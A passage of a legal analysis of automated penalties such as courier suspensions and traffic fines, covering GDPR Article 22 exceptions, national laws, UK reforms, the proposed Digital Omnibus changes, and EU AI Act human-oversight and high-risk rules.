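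Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, but that figure covers only one year and one of the two grounds. According to PPC Land, the authority has not published the total number of drivers affected. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4 per cent.

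The authority found no human involvement, so the fine offers little guidance on how much is enough. An organisation whose staff look quickly at each penalty will learn more from the 2023 judgment. The fine is more relevant to organisations that regard a temporary block as only a precaution and let software impose it.

### Employers who thought they were only supporting decisions

The ICO found a similar gap between procedure and practice in how UK employers use automated recruitment tools. Rejecting an applicant isn't a penalty, but the reviewer's task is much the same, because a manager receives a score and has to decide whether to act on it. *Meaningful human involvement*, part of the ICO's 2026 report on recruitment, reports that most employers believed their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence indicated that they were using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

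The tools commonly calculate a "fit" score from a candidate's written application and skills tests, using weights the recruiter sets for qualities such as resourcefulness. Employers generally required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select candidates for the next stage by hand. The employers argued that this made the process human, but they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when many people applied. The ICO often saw evidence suggesting that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates.

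In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and gives the manager the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review every score, but looks at the green candidates first, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes these rejections as solely automated.

This manager could open every answer, had received training and was apparently free to keep a candidate rated red in the process. The employer had provided most of what the criteria require, but the review failed because the manager did not use that access, training and freedom. By contrast, the ICO considers human involvement meaningful when a recruiter goes through all the scores, profiles and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides about each candidate.

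The ICO's findings come from its contact with employers and do not measure how often managers skip low-scoring applicants, or how many of the people they rejected deserved a closer look. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK personnel and recruitment professionals by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely. This is a different practice, because those employers do not claim that a person decides.

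According to the ICO, UK employers can either change the process so that a person is meaningfully involved in the decision about every candidate, or accept that the decisions are automated and apply the statutory safeguards.

In penalty cases, extremely low scores deserve particular attention because they can result from serious data errors, such as a broken phone that recorded every delivery as late. To save time, a dispatcher with a long list of proposed suspensions may study the couriers at 68 or 69, just below the threshold of 70, and approve the suspension of a courier at 20 without opening the file. The dispatcher would quickly find such an error in the file, but the low score makes opening it seem unnecessary.

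### When review covers some people and not others

Binns and Veale's *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021) describes five complications in applying Article 22 of the GDPR to decisions made in several stages, using simplified examples based on real systems. One is selective automation, in which a process has adequate human input in general but some people's cases receive none.

Suppose the platform's software proposes 1,000 suspensions a month. It automatically carries out the 800 with scores below 60 and sends the 200 with scores from 60 to just under 70 to a dispatcher, who studies them carefully and cancels 50. The platform could truthfully report that a person reviews suspensions and overturns a quarter of those reviewed. But this doesn't help a courier with a score of 55, because nobody reviewed their case.

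If the legal test applied to the process as a whole, the dispatcher's good work might keep all 1,000 suspensions outside Article 22. If it applies to each person, 800 of the suspensions are solely automated. The ICO applies it to each person, since it expects meaningful involvement in every decision and treats candidates in the same recruitment process differently. The GDPR's wording supports the same reading in the EU, because Article 22 gives the right to each individual and refers to a decision that affects "him or her".

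An organisation can still leave some cases to software if people review every proposed penalty. The platform's software might close 5,000 minor incidents a month without any penalty and send all 1,000 proposed suspensions to dispatchers. The couriers in the closed cases suffer no disadvantage that would call for a review. This saves staff time, although the platform may then need more dispatchers for the suspensions.

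Binns and Veale also ask whether an effect must occur or only be possible. If it must occur, Article 22 does not cover the automated suspension of a courier who was on holiday and never noticed, but does cover the same suspension of a colleague who lost a week's income.

It may also be unclear which step in a chain is the decision. An earlier automated step may rule out certain outcomes before a person becomes involved, and focusing on the last step can draw attention away from what the software did earlier. In a review of the article for Jotwell, the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt gives the example of software that estimates how much a customer is willing to pay. If a person then uses the estimate in a decision on insurance or housing, the estimate falls outside Article 22 because a person makes the final decision.

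A penalty process can have the same structure. Suppose a platform with 500 couriers wants to end five contracts. Its software selects 20 couriers, and a manager reads their files, speaks to each of them and chooses five. The manager's decision would very probably pass the test of meaningful involvement, but the software alone determined that the other 480 would keep their contracts. A courier selected because of a broken phone has to compete with 19 others to keep the contract, and a manager who sees only those 20 files cannot tell if dozens of couriers outside the list had worse records.

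The 2023 SCHUFA judgment partly solves this problem, because a score can itself be the decision if a later decision draws strongly on it. The judgment may not help here, since the manager did not simply follow the list but kept 15 of the 20 couriers. Binns and Veale expected courts and regulators to struggle to interpret the law clearly, fairly and consistently for many realistic processes of this kind. Until they manage to, the platform can reduce the risk by letting the manager see how the software chose the 20, compare them with couriers outside the list, and take someone off it without having to name a replacement.

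## When a penalty may be issued without prior review

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits penalties that have a legal or similarly significant effect if no person took a meaningful part in deciding them. Rijo lists the three exceptions in Article 22(2): the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person penalised has given explicit consent.

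An exception only allows an organisation to issue a penalty without a person reviewing it first. The organisation still needs a lawful basis for processing the data, and the penalty must still comply with the contract and with employment or consumer law.

### Necessity for a contract

Private organisations will usually consider the contract exception first, because couriers, employees and account holders all have a contract with the body that penalises them, and that contract often allows the penalty. But a clause that lets a platform suspend unreliable couriers does not make it necessary for software to suspend them before anyone has reviewed the case.

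The Article 29 Working Party interprets necessity narrowly in its guidelines. An automated decision is not necessary if there is an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. The Working Party accepts that the volume of cases can make routine human involvement impractical, and gives the example of an employer that receives an exceptionally large number of job applications.

An organisation that argues it has too many cases for human review should count the penalties its software proposes rather than the transactions it screens. For most penalties, that volume is smaller than it first appears. Suppose a platform's software proposes 1,000 suspensions a month and a dispatcher needs ten minutes to review each. That is about 167 hours of work, or roughly one full-time job. Automation would save the platform a salary, but the platform could clearly perform its contracts with couriers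 without it. A payment service that screens two million payments a day would need more than 4,000 people on eight-hour shifts to spend one minute on each payment. But it may block only 300 accounts a day, which six or seven people could review at ten minutes each.

Speed is a better argument than cost for issuing a penalty without prior review. If someone is emptying a stolen account, a block that takes effect in seconds protects the customer, while a review an hour later comes too late. Speed justifies a block for as long as the emergency lasts, which is often until a member of staff can look at the case. It does not justify leaving a driver suspended over a weekend because the fraud team works office hours. It is also a weak reason to penalise someone for a low customer rating without prior review, because the rating builds up over weeks or months, which leaves time for a review.

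An organisation cannot make automated decisions "necessary" just by writing automation into its terms. If a term such as "our system decides on suspensions automatically" were enough, any organisation could create its own exception, and the word "necessary" would have no function.

The exception also requires a contract between the person and the organisation that makes the decision. A credit agency such as SCHUFA typically has no contract with the people it scores. The courier's platform has a contract with the courier, but it does not need to send the courier's score to a second delivery company to perform that contract. If the second company draws strongly on the score, the platform will have trouble using this exception to justify calculating the score.

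### Explicit consent between unequal parties

Consent under the GDPR must be free, specific and informed, and the person can withdraw it at any time. For an automated decision, the person must also consent explicitly to that decision, so accepting general terms and conditions is not enough.

Workers can rarely refuse a request for consent freely. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board considers it problematic for employers to rely on consent because employees are unlikely to be able to refuse without fearing the consequences. It accepts consent only in exceptional cases, where refusing has no adverse effect. Self-employed couriers are not employees, but those who need a platform's work to pay the rent have much the same reason to consent.

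Couriers can also withdraw consent just before a penalty. Suppose a courier has 71 points and knows that the next late delivery will deduct 4.7 points, taking the score below the suspension line of 70. The courier can withdraw consent immediately. The platform must then have a person decide on the suspension, and it may not punish the courier for withdrawing. A platform that relies on consent therefore needs dispatchers who can take over at any time, which removes much of the saving.

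Consent is more plausible where people have a real alternative. A chess website might offer some tournaments in which software disqualifies suspected cheats at once and others in which a human arbiter decides, with the same entry fee and prizes. A player who chooses the first type has probably consented freely. An employer could similarly let employees choose whether software or a manager decides on discipline, but most would have little reason to choose software. The employer would also have to make sure that nobody suffered for choosing a manager.

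### Safeguards and sensitive data

Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least give the person the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. For these penalties, the law therefore requires human review on request rather than before the penalty is issued. A platform that automates suspensions under the contract exception breaches Article 22 if it has nobody to hear couriers' objections, even if automation was necessary.

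Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for sensitive data, which the GDPR calls special categories. These include data about health, ethnicity, religion and trade union membership, and biometric data used to identify someone. Rijo notes that automated decisions can use such data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. The contract exception alone is therefore not enough. The public interest must have a basis in EU or national law, so a private company cannot simply assert one.

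This rule affects ordinary workplace penalties more than employers may expect. Suppose an employer's software issues a warning after five absences in six months, including sick days. For an employee with three sick days and two unexplained absences, the warning depends on health data. The employer could exclude sick days from the count or have a manager decide whether to warn each employee whose record includes them. The second option works only if the manager's involvement is meaningful.

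Data can be sensitive even if it reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. In 2022 the Court of Justice held, in a Lithuanian case about officials' declarations of interests, that a partner's name can be sensitive because it may reveal a person's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a record of absences on strike days might reveal union membership. A platform that suspends a courier because a selfie does not match the photograph on file has an even weaker case, since the software uses biometric data to check the courier's identity. The platform would need explicit consent, with the difficulties described above, or a law that covers the check.

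### How national laws authorise automated penalties

The most useful exception for public authorities is Article 22(2)(b), which allows the decision if EU or national law authorises it. That law must apply to the organisation and include suitable measures to protect people's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. The safeguards in Article 22(3) do not apply automatically, because the authorising law has to supply its own. In the SCHUFA judgment, however, the Court of Justice read recital 71 as requiring that law to include at least the three safeguards listed in Article 22(3): human intervention, a chance to express a view and a way to challenge the decision.

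A law that only gives an authority the power to impose fines will rarely be enough to allow automated penalties without prior review, because a legislature that never considered automation is unlikely to have provided safeguards for it.

**Germany.** Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), in force since 2017, allows an authority to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is a choice about the consequence, such as whether to impose a charge and how high to set it. A margin of assessment is room to judge whether an open-ended condition has been met, for example whether someone is "reliable" enough to hold a licence.

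Whether a penalty may be issued without prior review can depend on a single word in the rule. If a hypothetical town bylaw states that the office "must charge EUR 50" when a registration is more than 30 days late, software can compare two dates and send the bill, provided that a legal provision permits this. If the bylaw states that the office "may charge up to EUR 50", someone has to decide whether a late registrant who spent the month in hospital should pay. A town that set its software to charge everyone the full amount would fail to exercise its discretion.

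Cases decided automatically under section 35a can still involve complicated facts, so section 24 of the same Act requires the authority to consider relevant facts the person reports that the automatic procedure would have missed. If someone writes that they submitted the form on time at another office, the authority must answer that point. Section 35a is a model for administrative charges and withdrawals, but it does not itself authorise German traffic fines because the Act excludes regulatory offences, including ordinary speeding and parking offences.

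**France.** In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Constitutional Council upheld a provision that allows public authorities to base an individual decision solely on an algorithm. Senators had challenged it, partly because of self-learning algorithms. The Council relied on several conditions:

- The authority must tell the person that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. If it cannot disclose them without revealing a protected secret, it may not base the decision solely on the algorithm.
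- The person must be able to appeal to the authority, which may not decide that appeal solely by algorithm.
- The algorithm may not use sensitive data.
- The authority must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it worked in their case.

The Council concluded from the last condition that an authority may not base such a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. An authority could still use machine learning if it trained a model on past cases, examined the result and approved a fixed version for use, as long as it could explain the outcome to each person. It could not let the model adjust its weights every night and penalise people the next morning under rules that no official has seen. Even a fixed version may fail the test if the model is very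 complex, because approving it does not enable an official to explain what it did in a particular case.

The German test is thus whether the decision requires any judgment, while the French test is mainly whether the authority can explain the software. A fixed late charge would have a good chance of passing both. A score estimating a permit holder's "reliability" would probably fail the German test, even if the authority could explain every point of the score.

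### A Dutch speeding fine, step by step

Traffic fines are the most familiar example of a penalty that a state issues in large numbers. In the Netherlands, the Administrative Enforcement of Traffic Regulations Act (known by its Dutch initials, Wahv) covers most minor offences. It lets officials impose a fine for conduct that they observed themselves or that equipment established automatically. The process for a speeding fine runs roughly as follows, with invented speeds:

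1. A roadside camera measures a car at 61 km/h where the limit is 50, and photographs the number plate.
2. The authorities subtract 3 km/h for possible measurement error. This leaves 58 km/h, or 8 km/h over the limit.
3. A fixed tariff gives the amount for that excess.
4. The vehicle register supplies the name of the registered keeper. If the authorities cannot immediately establish who was driving, the keeper is liable for the fine.
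5. The Central Judicial Collection Agency sends the fine to the keeper. This has to happen within four months of the offence.
6. The keeper can appeal to the public prosecutor within six weeks, and after that to a court.

The first five steps involve measuring, subtracting and looking things up. The legislature has already made the difficult decisions by setting the fine for each amount over the limit and holding keepers responsible for offences committed with their cars. An official who checked the file before the fine went out could catch a misread number plate, but would not learn why the driver was speeding.

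Other facts become known only through an appeal. The Act provides, for instance, for keepers who can show that someone used the car against their will or that they had rented it out for a short period. The camera and the register may not show either fact. Review on request suits this penalty fairly well because the amount is usually modest, the rule is public and the keeper holds much of the missing evidence. The courier's suspension lacks most of these features. Its formula may be secret, the loss of income starts at once, and the platform holds most of the records.

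### Criminal penalties and the comparison with China

Where the police, prosecutors or similar authorities punish criminal offences, Article 11 of the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive replaces Article 22. It allows a solely automated decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person, or significantly affects them, only if a law authorises the decision and guarantees human intervention. A contract or the person's consent is not enough. Such decisions may use sensitive data only with suitable safeguards, and the directive prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination based on such data.

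An offence can be criminal for this purpose even if national law calls it administrative. In a 2021 case about Latvian penalty points, the Court of Justice considered how national law classifies the offence, the nature of the offence and the severity of the possible penalty. It found that traffic offences leading to penalty points were criminal, although Latvian law called them administrative. It still applied the GDPR to the road safety agency that disclosed the points, because the agency was not an authority covered by the directive. A body that issues traffic fines should therefore check both the offence and its own status. Under either the GDPR or the directive, it needs a statute that authorises the automation and contains safeguards.

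Article 41 of China's Administrative Penalty Law, which has applied in its present form since July 2021, requires an authority to review records from electronic monitoring devices, such as traffic cameras, before using them as evidence for a penalty. The authority must check that the records are true, clear, complete and accurate. The device itself must pass a legal and a technical review before it is used, and the authority must publish its location and mark it clearly. The authority must also inform the person concerned promptly and may not restrict their right to make a statement or a defence.

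On paper, Article 41 is stricter than the Dutch scheme, because every record must be reviewed before it can support a fine. But it places this duty on the authority and does not expressly say that a person must carry out the review. An authority might argue that software which rejects blurred images is enough. The review also covers only the quality of the record, so a sharp image of a car in a bus lane would pass even if a police officer had waved the driver into that lane. Under European law, the test is whether a person could change the decision. Someone who may only accept or reject the photograph has a narrower task, although rejecting it would stop the fine.

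### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The United Kingdom used to prohibit solely automated decisions with significant effects by default. Since 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR have allowed most of them, as long as the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation no longer has to show that automation is necessary for a contract or authorised by law. Sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018* set separate rules for the police and other bodies that enforce criminal law.

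| | EU GDPR, Article 22 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | UK criminal enforcement, sections 50A to 50D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects covered | Legal or similarly significant | Legal or similarly significant | The same, but only if adverse |
| Ordinary data | Contract, law or explicit consent | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed with safeguards |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent or substantial public interest | Explicit consent; or a contract or law, together with substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a law that requires or authorises the decision |
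| Human review after the decision | On request, or as the authorising law provides | On request | On request, or without a request where an exemption applies |

In Lyon, the courier's platform would have to show that automated suspension is necessary for the contract, which raises the question of whether a dispatcher could have done the work. The change removes that question in Leeds, where the platform could suspend the courier automatically for a low score, tell them about the decision, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The platform's costs would then depend largely on how many couriers object.

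The same UK reform created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", such as preventing crime, that organisations can rely on without weighing them against the person's interests. However, Article 22B prohibits significant decisions that are solely automated and rely even partly on this basis. A platform that automatically suspends couriers for suspected fraud therefore needs another lawful basis, most likely the ordinary legitimate interests test, which does require that weighing.

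Under the rules for criminal enforcement, an authority does not have to inform the person or offer a way to contest the decision if this exemption is necessary for one of five reasons, such as to avoid prejudicing an investigation. The authority must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The law requires this review without a request because a suspect who doesn't know about a decision cannot ask for one. Private organisations could also review decisions without a request when the people affected are unlikely to complain.

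Under section 50D, a minister may also change the scope of these rules by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify whether certain cases have meaningful human involvement or whether certain effects are similarly significant. Article 22D contains corresponding powers covering other organisations. Before relying on the examples in the ICO's draft guidance, an organisation should check for any such regulations and for a final version of the guidance.

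### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU laws on data and technology. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which such decisions are allowed. It would also have changed the contract exception so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

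The Commission wanted to provide greater legal certainty, and that aim has some merit. If an automated decision is necessary only when no human could make it, hardly any decision qualifies, because people decided on loans and dismissals long before computers did. The present text requires less than that, but companies cannot easily tell how much less.

Critics feared that the new wording would let companies define necessity for themselves. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), policy officer at the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), argued in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that automation could become lawful "simply because the business model depends on it". For example, if the courier's platform never hires dispatchers, its service cannot run without automated suspensions, and it could present its own staffing decision as a necessity. Under the present reading, it has to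 explain why it could not hire one dispatcher for 1,000 cases a month.

The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to the proposal. The Council's first draft compromise, of February 2026, seemed to end the matter. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to the structure of Article 22, and Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* said the draft removed all substance from the Commission's plan.

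Part of the idea then reappeared. A revised text of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), includes a recital 38 on Article 22, and so does the draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The recital restores the description of Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with exceptions. But it also keeps the Commission's point about contracts: the fact that a human could take the decision "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing". (The controller is the organisation responsible for the data.)

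Recital 38 adds that an organisation with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one. The Working Party's test is wider because the less intrusive method may also be a human decision. As an aid to interpretation, the recital would weaken the best argument against automated suspensions under the contract exception. A platform would still have to show that the suspension itself was necessary for the contract, and the recital does not affect the safeguards in Article 22(3).

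The Council agreed its mandate on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Two summaries of the mandate, Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) and one by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, cover the definition of personal data, cookies and breach notifications but do not mention Article 22. A summary can easily omit one recital, so we cannot tell from these whether recital 38 survived from June. Anyone whose plans depend on the contract exception should check the mandate itself, ST 14756/26, which White links to in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

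On 10 November 2026, the law firm Lewis Silkin wrote that the Council would negotiate once Parliament had agreed its own position. According to the June draft, EU leaders had called in March for agreement on all pending simplification packages before the end of 2026, but Lewis Silkin now gives the end of 2027 as the target. Until a new regulation applies, the existing text and its narrow reading of necessity still govern penalties in the EU. If a company dismisses its reviewers now in expectation of the new wording, each automated suspension it issues in the meantime could breach the current rule.

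## What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

Even if an exception in Article 22 of the GDPR lets a platform suspend a courier before anyone has looked at the case, the platform must still comply with the AI Act. If the software is a high-risk AI system, its provider must design it so that people can oversee it, and its deployer must assign capable people to do so. A platform that develops its own scoring system is both provider and deployer. According to *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a post on the law blog Data Protection Report, an organisation can also become a provider by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. An employer might do this by having a chatbot rank staff for disciplinary warnings.

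### Penalty systems on the high-risk list

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the most detailed explanation so far, describes the list as exhaustive. The four areas that matter most for penalties are work, education, public benefits and law enforcement.

Point 4(b) covers AI systems used at work for decisions on working conditions, promotion or termination, for allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating performance and behaviour. It also applies to self-employed people who work through platforms. One of the Commission's examples is a tutoring platform that scores tutors on student ratings, completed lessons and punctuality. It suspends a tutor's account for a month if the score stays below 4 out of 5 for three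 weeks, and deactivates the account permanently if ratings remain low. In another example, a scheduling system gives lower-ranked workers less important and possibly fewer shifts, which closely resembles the courier's loss of first choice of shifts.

The Commission considers monitoring or evaluating workers enough on its own for an AI system to count as high-risk, even if pay and hours stay the same. The Act therefore covers some systems whose effects are too minor for Article 22 of the GDPR. If a courier's score falls from 92 to 87 without any consequence, Article 22 does not apply, but the AI system that calculated the score can still be high-risk.

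The draft leaves out systems that an employer uses exclusively for safety or to protect property and company assets. A platform might argue that this exclusion covers its fraud detection. That argument weakens once the system suspends drivers, because it then also controls their access to work.

In education, point 3(d) covers systems that monitor students and detect prohibited behaviour during tests, such as proctoring software that analyses keystrokes and faces in an online exam. The draft excludes software that checks homework or essays for plagiarism, because students do that work without supervision. A student could fail a course in either case, so the classification does not depend on how severe the penalty is.

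Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system that only flags possible fraud is also covered, even if a case handler then investigates. The Commission reasons that the flag can itself lead to a delay or suspension of benefits.

In law enforcement, point 6 includes assessing the risk that someone will offend, profiling people during criminal investigations and evaluating the reliability of evidence. The draft excludes administrative offences, but here too, the label national law gives an offence does not settle whether it is excluded. An ordinary speed camera would probably fall outside point 6 anyway, because measuring speed and reading a number plate are not on the list.

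### Systems outside the high-risk rules

Because the list in Annex III is exhaustive, a serious penalty can come from a system that is not high-risk. For example, the list does not include systems that social networks use to suspend users. Point 5(b) covers credit scoring but excludes the detection of financial fraud, so it usually won't cover an automatic freeze on a bank account. Article 22 of the GDPR may still apply to both suspensions and freezes.

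Software must also meet the Act's definition of AI, which requires it to infer from its input how to generate outputs. Recital 12 excludes systems that automatically carry out rules defined solely by people. The European Commission notes in the draft's general principles that not every automated decision-making system falls under the Act. The software behind the EUR 10 deduction for lateness almost certainly falls outside it.

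The courier's score may not come from AI either. If someone at the platform decided to deduct about 4.7 points for each late delivery, the software only subtracts. It would probably become AI if the platform trained a model on past deliveries to set the deduction for each kind of delay. So a platform can avoid the AI Act by going back to a fixed formula, but the score would still be profiling under the GDPR.

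### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt a system on the Annex III list if it does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepares for an assessment.

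The provider makes this assessment itself and, under the draft, must document the result and register the system in an EU database. In one of the Commission's examples, a system compiles attendance records into monthly reports for managers. It qualifies as preparatory because it gives no scores or recommendations and does not flag anyone. If the system also put a red mark next to employees who seemed unreliable, the exemption would no longer apply.

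The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and the AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. The exemption is meant for systems with little influence on the outcome, whereas a profile already contains a judgement about the person. Most AI systems that select people for penalties produce such a judgement. The courier's score is one, even if a dispatcher uses it only to decide which files to read.

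One of the Commission's examples is hard to reconcile with this rule. A human proctor suspects a student of cheating and uses an AI system to compare the student's keystrokes and mouse movements with known cheating patterns. The draft exempts the system because it improves a completed human activity. But the comparison looks like an evaluation of the student's behaviour, and the proctor has only a suspicion so far. A provider should be cautious about relying on this example, at least until the Commission adopts a final version.

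A provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by requiring a person to approve the output. The Commission treats human involvement as irrelevant to classification, except as evidence that the system's task is minor. By contrast, the restriction on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision.

### What the provider must build

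Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Providers can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

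| Article 14(4) | What overseers must be able to do | On the courier's platform (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | The manual explains that the app cannot tell a slow courier from a slow restaurant, and a dashboard shows sudden rises in suspensions |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | The screen shows the delivery records before the proposed suspension |
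| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | The screen lists the deliveries that lowered the score and describes the score as a prediction |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The dispatcher can cancel a suspension and restore the courier's choice of shifts |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | The dispatcher can halt all suspensions while orders continue to reach couriers |

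Point (b) is unusual because it names a psychological tendency, automation bias. It requires the provider to help overseers stay aware of this bias, but not to show that they resist it. An on-screen warning might satisfy the wording even if experiments showed that dispatchers who read it kept approving wrong suspensions.

For the override in point (d) to work, the dispatcher would need to be able to restore the courier's account and also either correct the record or stop the model from acting on it. Otherwise, the score stays at 68 and the software may suspend the courier again the next morning.

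### What the deployer owes

Under Article 26, the deployer must use the system according to the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not set a minimum number of overseers or minutes per case. A platform with one dispatcher for 240 suspensions a day could still struggle to show that it gave that dispatcher the necessary support.

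The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to believe the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the automatically generated logs that it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. These logs can show whether an overseer opened a file before approving a penalty, if the provider designed them to record that.

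An employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. This duty applies only to employers, so a platform may argue that it does not cover self-employed couriers. The broader duty in Article 26(11) would still apply. It requires any deployer of an Annex III system that makes or helps make decisions about people to tell those people that they are subject to the system. Article 86 adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

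### The two-person rule

Article 14(5) applies only to remote biometric identification systems, which identify people without their active participation, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified and confirmed it.

The two-person check in Article 14(5) covers only remote biometric identification systems, although IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* describes it as a rule for decisions made with biometric identification systems. A delivery platform that compares a courier's selfie with the photograph on file is verifying a claimed identity, which the Commission's draft treats as a different activity. Article 14(5) therefore does not require two people to confirm a failed match, although the GDPR's limits on biometric data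 still apply. EU or national law can also waive the check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

The rule could apply to a football club that uses cameras to identify banned supporters, if the law allows the cameras. Two employees would have to confirm that the man at the gate is the man in the database, but they would not have to consider whether he deserved the ban.

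### Whether a person must approve each penalty

Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee, but it contains no general duty for a person to approve each penalty before it takes effect. Such a duty would leave little need for the special rule on biometric matches. Paragraph 4 also lists reversing an output among the overseer's powers, which suggests that some outputs may take effect before the overseer intervenes.

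The Commission's draft offers some further support. It includes fully automated decisions about workers in point 4(b) and classifies the tutoring platform's automatic suspensions as high-risk rather than prohibited. However, it warns that a listed use is not necessarily lawful, and automatic suspensions may well breach the GDPR.

The word "effectively" in Article 14(1) could support a stricter reading. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to fundamental rights, among other things. For a courier who relies on weekend earnings, reversing the suspension on Monday prevents very little harm. A provider could reasonably conclude that oversight of automatic suspensions is effective only if someone reviews each one before it takes effect. If the provider puts this in its instructions for use, the deployer has to follow it, so whether the AI Act leads to prior review for a particular system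 can depend on the provider's assessment of the risks.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also reads more into Article 14 than its wording states. It treats effective oversight as including ensuring that overseers stay aware of automation bias and properly understand the system's limits, whereas the article requires only that the system enable them to do so. If the dispatchers receive a good manual and never open it, the provider may have complied with the wording, but the oversight would not be effective in the paper's sense.

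Even so, this reading covers what overseers must know but sets no minimum number of cases for them to examine. A well-trained dispatcher could satisfy it while monitoring the system as a whole and opening only a few files.

### The same courier under both laws

The four versions of the courier's platform in the table show how much the two laws differ, assuming that the high-risk rules already apply and that the platform meets its other duties.

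| How the platform works | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model suspends accounts immediately; a dispatcher monitors it and can reverse suspensions or stop it | Probably complies | Breach, unless an exception applies |
| A dispatcher examines each case before suspension, but nobody can stop the model and couriers do not know about it | Breach | Outside Article 22 |
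| A fixed formula suspends accounts immediately | Does not apply | Breach, unless an exception applies |
| A trained model calculates a score with no consequences | Applies | Does not apply |

In the first version, suppose that for an hour an app update records every delivery as late, and the model suspends 60 couriers. The dispatcher notices the rise in suspensions, stops the system and restores the accounts. This oversight served the purpose of Article 14 because it kept the error from spreading. But no person decided on any of the suspensions before they took effect, so the platform needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR for each one.

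In the second version, Article 22 does not restrict the suspension because the dispatcher really made the decision. The platform has still breached Article 26 by failing to inform the couriers. The provider has breached Article 14 if a way to stop the system would have been appropriate and proportionate, as it probably would be for software that proposes hundreds of suspensions.

Article 26(3) expressly leaves the deployer's duties under other laws, such as the GDPR, intact.

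### When a score becomes social scoring

Human oversight cannot make a prohibited system lawful. Article 5(1)(c) bans AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the resulting score leads to detrimental treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate to the behaviour, or in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data originated. The ban applies to companies as well as public authorities.

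Suppose the platform belongs to a group of companies that also rents out flats, and the letting company rejects couriers with reliability scores below 80. Late meal deliveries would then affect someone's housing, which is very probably an unrelated context. Behaviour outside work can also affect treatment at work, for example if the group lowers a courier's work score because of late payments in its online shop. But a second delivery company that uses the score to select couriers is working in much the same context, so the first part of the ban probably does not apply to it.

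The second part can apply even if the platform uses the score only internally. Losing first choice of shifts for a week after three late deliveries might be proportionate, but permanent deactivation for the same deliveries would be much harder to justify, especially if a restaurant caused one of the delays. The Act does not specify the limit. A breach can cost a platform up to EUR 35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so it has good reason to document why each penalty fits the conduct.

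### Dates, guidelines and standards

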